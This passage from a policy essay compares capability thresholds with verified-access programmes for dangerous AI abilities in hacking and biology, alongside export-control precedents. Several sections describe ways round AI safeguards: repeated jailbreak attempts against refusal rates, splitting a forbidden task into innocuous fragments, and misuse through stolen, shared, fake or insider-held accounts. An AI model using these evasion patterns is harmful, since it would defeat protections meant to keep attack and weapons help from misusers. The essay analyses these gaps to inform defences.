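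Supporters of thresholds reply that crossing one need not mean a ban. It can instead trigger protections that fall mainly on suspicious requests. The outcome then depends on how good those protections are. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 83%:

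1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83

The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and treats high-risk accounts more strictly. But the calculation shows why refusals alone are not enough for a model at the Critical level.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the volunteers with AI never showed the models a picture of their work, and a more practised user might have got much better help. OpenAI's August announcement suggests applying the stricter rules as soon as a company cannot rule out the danger. This protects the public better than waiting for proof, but it makes the threshold less selective as models improve. If no company can rule out a danger, every leading model will be above the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so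 took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Tools added later can also change the result. OpenAI's description of Astra's ability includes the words "with the right tools and access". Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to models connected to laboratory automation, or to newer systems that specialise in biology. A developer can test its model with the best tools available, and the EU code requires signatories to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would. If better tools appear after release, the developer can repeat the tests, but it can act on the results only if it still hosts the model.

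The American framework nevertheless excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. A developer that plans to give its model to everyone may gain little from a voluntary review before release, and restricting published weights would raise the free speech questions that the encryption cases left unresolved. But if a model's danger depends on what it can do, the exclusion is hard to justify, because an open-weight model that could hack as well as Astra would be more dangerous than Astra.

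Capability thresholds also go out of date, because the tests used to apply them become outdated. More efficient training methods undermine limits on computing power but not capability thresholds, which apply to what the resulting model can do. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer rank better models. Laboratory trials are slow, and Anthropic complains that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. The Active Site results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

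Developers can revise their thresholds. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and the last changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely. Frequent revision keeps a rule relevant, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether the company has corrected a mistake or changed a threshold because it was inconvenient.

A definition based on the "state of the art" updates itself, but it can exclude models that are still dangerous. A model that can break into a power company's network in August would no longer be state of the art once better models appeared, though it could still break into the same network. Excluding it would make sense only if defenders had repaired their systems in the meantime. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling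 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how the government will pay for it. The same analysis warns that major developers could decline to take part in the reviews.

### The four tasks again

Finding software flaws is the task that capability thresholds cover best. OpenAI, the EU code and the American order all measure it, and a computer can confirm the result, so a regulator can identify the models that are good at it before release. But the test cannot show whether a user wants to repair a flaw or exploit it.

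Whether safety rules and tests cover protein design depends on the kind of model. A large chatbot that helps with biology will go through its developer's tests for biological weapons. A small model that only designs proteins may belong to a university with no safety framework, and the EU code would not cover it because the code applies only to general-purpose models. The American order would not count protein design in either model because it measures only hacking ability. The first check on a dangerous design might then come when someone orders the DNA.

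No threshold in the table covers describing objects in satellite images. A model could become far better at picking out artillery targets without reaching any of them, because the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Khlaaf and her co-authors criticise the debate for this omission. A regulator could add a threshold for finding targets, but it would also affect relief agencies that use the same capability to count trucks.

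Translation rightly crosses no threshold, but people who use a model only to translate may still lose access if another of its abilities crosses one, much as Legion's users did when Fable 5 went offline. OpenAI instead limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions and released the rest, so most people could still use it to translate. Capability thresholds therefore leave translation available only if restrictions apply just to the dangerous ability, which requires safeguards that can distinguish that ability from the others.

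## Sorting by user: verified access to AI models

A filter that examines only the request often cannot tell a defender from an attacker, because both may ask for the same working attack. Developers have therefore started to use verified access, which means giving a model, or its riskier functions, only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. This way, they don't have to decide whether the model as a whole is civilian, military or dangerous.

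Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos is for approved security teams and life scientists.

### From application to withdrawal

If a firm that tests hospital networks wants Claude to write working attacks, it must first prove its identity under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The business gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm then describes its work. For attack functions, it also needs evidence that it does this work, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.

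Anthropic then places the firm in a tier, which determines what Claude will do for it. In an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic called some activities, such as writing ransomware, almost always malicious and offered no ordinary way to apply for an exception. Other activities, such as exploiting software flaws, also have defensive uses, so approved defenders could use Claude for them.

After approval, Anthropic monitors use and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Monitoring is the main advantage of verified access over ordinary end-use control. An exporter who sells a pump rarely learns what the buyer does with it, but a developer that runs the model itself can compare each request with the user's declared purpose.

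### Project Glasswing and the cybersecurity programmes

Anthropic first tried this on a large scale in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations joined them.

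By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. All had to meet its security requirements, and an attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the harm an attack could cause is a sensible way to ration a scarce defensive tool, but it selects the users with the most to protect, who may not be the least likely to misuse it.

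Two hundred organisations is also a small group. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it opened Mythos models to applicants through the Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered weaker models. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with two tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is for | Main conditions |
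|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity check; no default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attacks | Evidence of expertise, background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |
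| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking repairs | Identity check; individuals must be adults |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, controlled research on flaws | Separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only for the Red tier. It also restricts Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Like the American export rule on hacking tools, this restriction depends on the owner's consent, which is far easier to document than good intentions.

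Anthropic also considers the applicant's customers and country. In an October version of its rules, it said it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose what they get. These customer groups are close to three of the four domains that the Human Brain Project's ethics group proposed to examine. Anthropic also weighs the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel an organisation to hand over its access, so it may refuse an honest company because of what the company's government could demand.

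### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government helped choose who could use a new general-purpose model. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released it to a small group of partners on 26 June.

OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, and that its criteria were unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners. Holmberg's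 *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House then cleared a general release for 9 July.

The delay lasted only 13 days, but it affected every function of the model, so a translator had to wait as long as a penetration tester. Verified access is much less burdensome when everyone gets the model and only the risky functions require approval, as in Daybreak.

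### Access for biologists

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. An applicant's research must fit its institution's mission, and the institution must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. The institution must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

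OpenAI has a separate model for specialised research, GPT-Rosalind. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service that the company offers to selected institutions. The service gives more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks those associated with weapons.

Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In August 2026 it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its weaker Opus models while it set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. By late November, researchers could apply through the programme for access to Mythos 5.2.

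A user's purpose is harder to check in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can produce a letter from the network's owner, but a pathogen has no owner whose permission would show that the work is legitimate. The developer has to rely on the reputation and internal controls of the researcher's institution. These are reasonable evidence about a large university, but weaker evidence about each person who works there.

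### Approved buyers in export control

Export officials have approved some buyers in advance since June 2007, when BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) revised the agency's China rules and created the Validated End-User programme. Once officials approved a factory in China, American suppliers could send it specified goods without a licence for each shipment.

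Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), officials had to consider whether the buyer had a record of working exclusively on "civil" uses. BIS later replaced "civil" with "appropriate", which gives officials more discretion over which uses to accept. They also consider the buyer's compliance with export law. According to CustomsMobile, the buyer must keep records, use the goods only for authorised purposes and let American officials inspect its site. By June 2026 the regulations included a version of these rules for data centres.

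A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments decides which buyers to approve or remove. Approval requires a unanimous vote, but removal requires only a majority, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

Approval proved easy to lose. In August 2025 the Commerce Department removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese plants from the programme, as well as a company listed as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the programme a "loophole" and said the change put the companies "on par with their competitors". MLex's *US Commerce removes certain export privileges for Intel, Samsung* (2025) reported that Commerce expected about 1,000 extra licence applications. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*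 reported that the two companies then received annual licences for 2026.

The episode shows that an approved user's access depends on government policy as well as on its own conduct. A hospital that builds its security around Mythos could also lose the model overnight, whereas a factory that loses its approval keeps the machines it has already installed.

An AI developer has better information than an export inspector, who visits occasionally and sees machines rather than designs. But the developer also has far more to monitor, because a single customer may send thousands of requests a day, while a chip factory receives a limited number of shipments.

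### Where the checks fail

**Stolen and shared accounts.** A thief who takes over an approved account can do everything its owner could. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived access keys even in its lowest tier. These measures work well against theft, but they don't stop an owner from lending out the account and security key. Rivals who want to copy a model may also open thousands of fake accounts, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes.

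**Insiders.** Mythos Preview had only about 50 partners when an unauthorised group began using it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026), and the group had used the model continuously since its release. The group reportedly carried out no cyber attacks, but careful selection of customers had not protected the model against someone on the supplier's side.

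**Approved users can still misuse a model.** A criminal can found a real company, and an honest employee can later start misusing their access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Larger programmes admit more of these users. If one approved organisation in 5,000 were a front for criminals, a programme with 200 members would probably include none, but one with 300,000 would include about 60. Anthropic could choose the Glasswing partners by hand, but it cannot do that for the hundreds of thousands of users it expects to need access.

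**Harmless-looking fragments.** A user can divide a forbidden task into requests that each look like ordinary programming or biology. OpenAI tries to detect this by reviewing flagged activity across an account's conversations. That helps if one account sends all the fragments, but a developer cannot see what the same person asks a competitor's model.

Privacy rules make such reviews harder. Anthropic is introducing a system in which large customers store their own data, automated monitoring checks it, and, by default, the customer carries out any human review. A bank will want this arrangement, but it also leaves a dishonest customer to investigate itself.

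**Checking users' nationality.** The new programmes would only partly help Anthropic obey another order like the June 2026 directive, which barred foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic accepts driving licences as proof of identity, but these usually don't show citizenship. It also approves each organisation as a whole and lets the administrator add staff. Anthropic could now exclude foreign organisations quickly, but it would have to ask American ones about their employees' nationality.

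Anyone can use an open-weight model without applying, so verified access can at most delay the spread of an ability until someone releases an open-weight model that has it. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

A delay is still valuable if defenders use it. The Glasswing partners seem to have done so, since they found 10,000 flaws, but Anthropic says that confirming, reporting and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them. Attackers can still exploit any flaw that remains unrepaired when the delay ends.

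### Who chooses the users

The main objection to verified access is that it gives a few companies power over everyone else's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

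Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it sells its own security scanner, Claude Security, which began using Mythos 5 in August. Anthropic was working with selected partners to build the model into their products, but in October other companies could still only register interest in building on the programme's models. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for products whose users cannot instruct the model directly. It had a safety reason to move slowly, since every new product is another way to reach the model, but it was also deciding when competitors could enter its market.

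Small firms find the requirements harder to meet. A penetration testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can qualify for Red Team Access only if it is at least a year old and has two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Independent researchers cannot apply for that tier, regardless of skill.

Foreign researchers may wait longer for access. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign ones. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A hospital in an excluded country faces the same criminals as an American hospital but has weaker tools to defend itself.

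Users also give up privacy. Individuals have to show OpenAI a government ID and go through further identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Security researchers who expose government spyware have good reason not to want their names stored with their questions.

Part of Anthropic's reply is that access has widened quickly. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, gives applicants for higher tiers a lower tier while they wait if they qualify for it, and has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only specific results instead of direct access to the model. For example, a company can receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs without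 being able to instruct the model to write an attack.

This is the best option for small organisations, which often have nobody who could use an unrestricted model. It does less for independent researchers, whose work is to ask questions that product designers didn't anticipate. The results can also be dangerous, because a list of unrepaired flaws in open-source software would help anyone who wants to attack the organisations using that software.

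Publishing the criteria for access would answer another part of the objection. Anthropic has published fairly detailed criteria, which is more than the government did for GPT-5.6. If officials published an export control on dangerous abilities, as Mayer Brown suggests, the same rule could state which users qualify for access to them. The Validated End-User programme shows that a government can publish its criteria and the names of approved buyers. Companies would still need to keep some fraud checks secret, because impostors could prepare for any they knew about.

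Neither company's published rules describe an independent appeal. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The lack of an appeal matters because developers make mistakes. OpenAI, for example, removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

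An outside reviewer could examine the confidential evidence, correct an obvious error and require a reason for each refusal. Export law is a poor model for such reviews. The committee that approves validated end-users also decides whether to take organisations off the Entity List, and according to CustomsMobile, those decisions are final, with no appeal under the usual procedure. A similar rule would be hard to justify for a tool that hospitals may come to depend on. The developer could still suspend a suspicious account immediately and let the user appeal afterwards.

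### The four tasks, sorted by user

Nearly all translation is harmless, so asking millions of people for their passports before they can use it would take up their time and reduce their privacy without making anyone safer. A capability threshold handles translation better, because translation doesn't cross it and people can use it anonymously. Verified access does equally well only if the developer leaves translation open to everyone, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do.

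Verified access sorts people who look for software flaws much better than a threshold, which can identify a model that writes attacks but not a user who has permission to launch one. Since September, Anthropic has let anyone search for flaws with Fable, but it redirects requests to write attacks to its weaker Opus models and reserves its strongest help for approved users. Defenders and intruders both search for flaws, so the check comes after that step, when a defender can show the owner's consent and an intruder would have to fake it.

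In protein design, checking users lets a vaccine laboratory do work that a developer would otherwise block for everyone. The check is weaker than in cybersecurity because it depends on the laboratory's reputation. It also does not cover small design models that anyone can download. A regulator that tested those models against a threshold before release would at least identify the dangerous ones.

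Verified access could improve most on present thresholds for describing satellite images, a task those thresholds ignore. A developer can usually tell a relief agency from an artillery unit by who holds the account. But neither company's verification programme covers image description, and an agency could pass its truck counts to an army. Even when the developer knows that its customer is an army, it still has to decide whether that is a reason to refuse. Anthropic and the Pentagon could not settle that question by contract.
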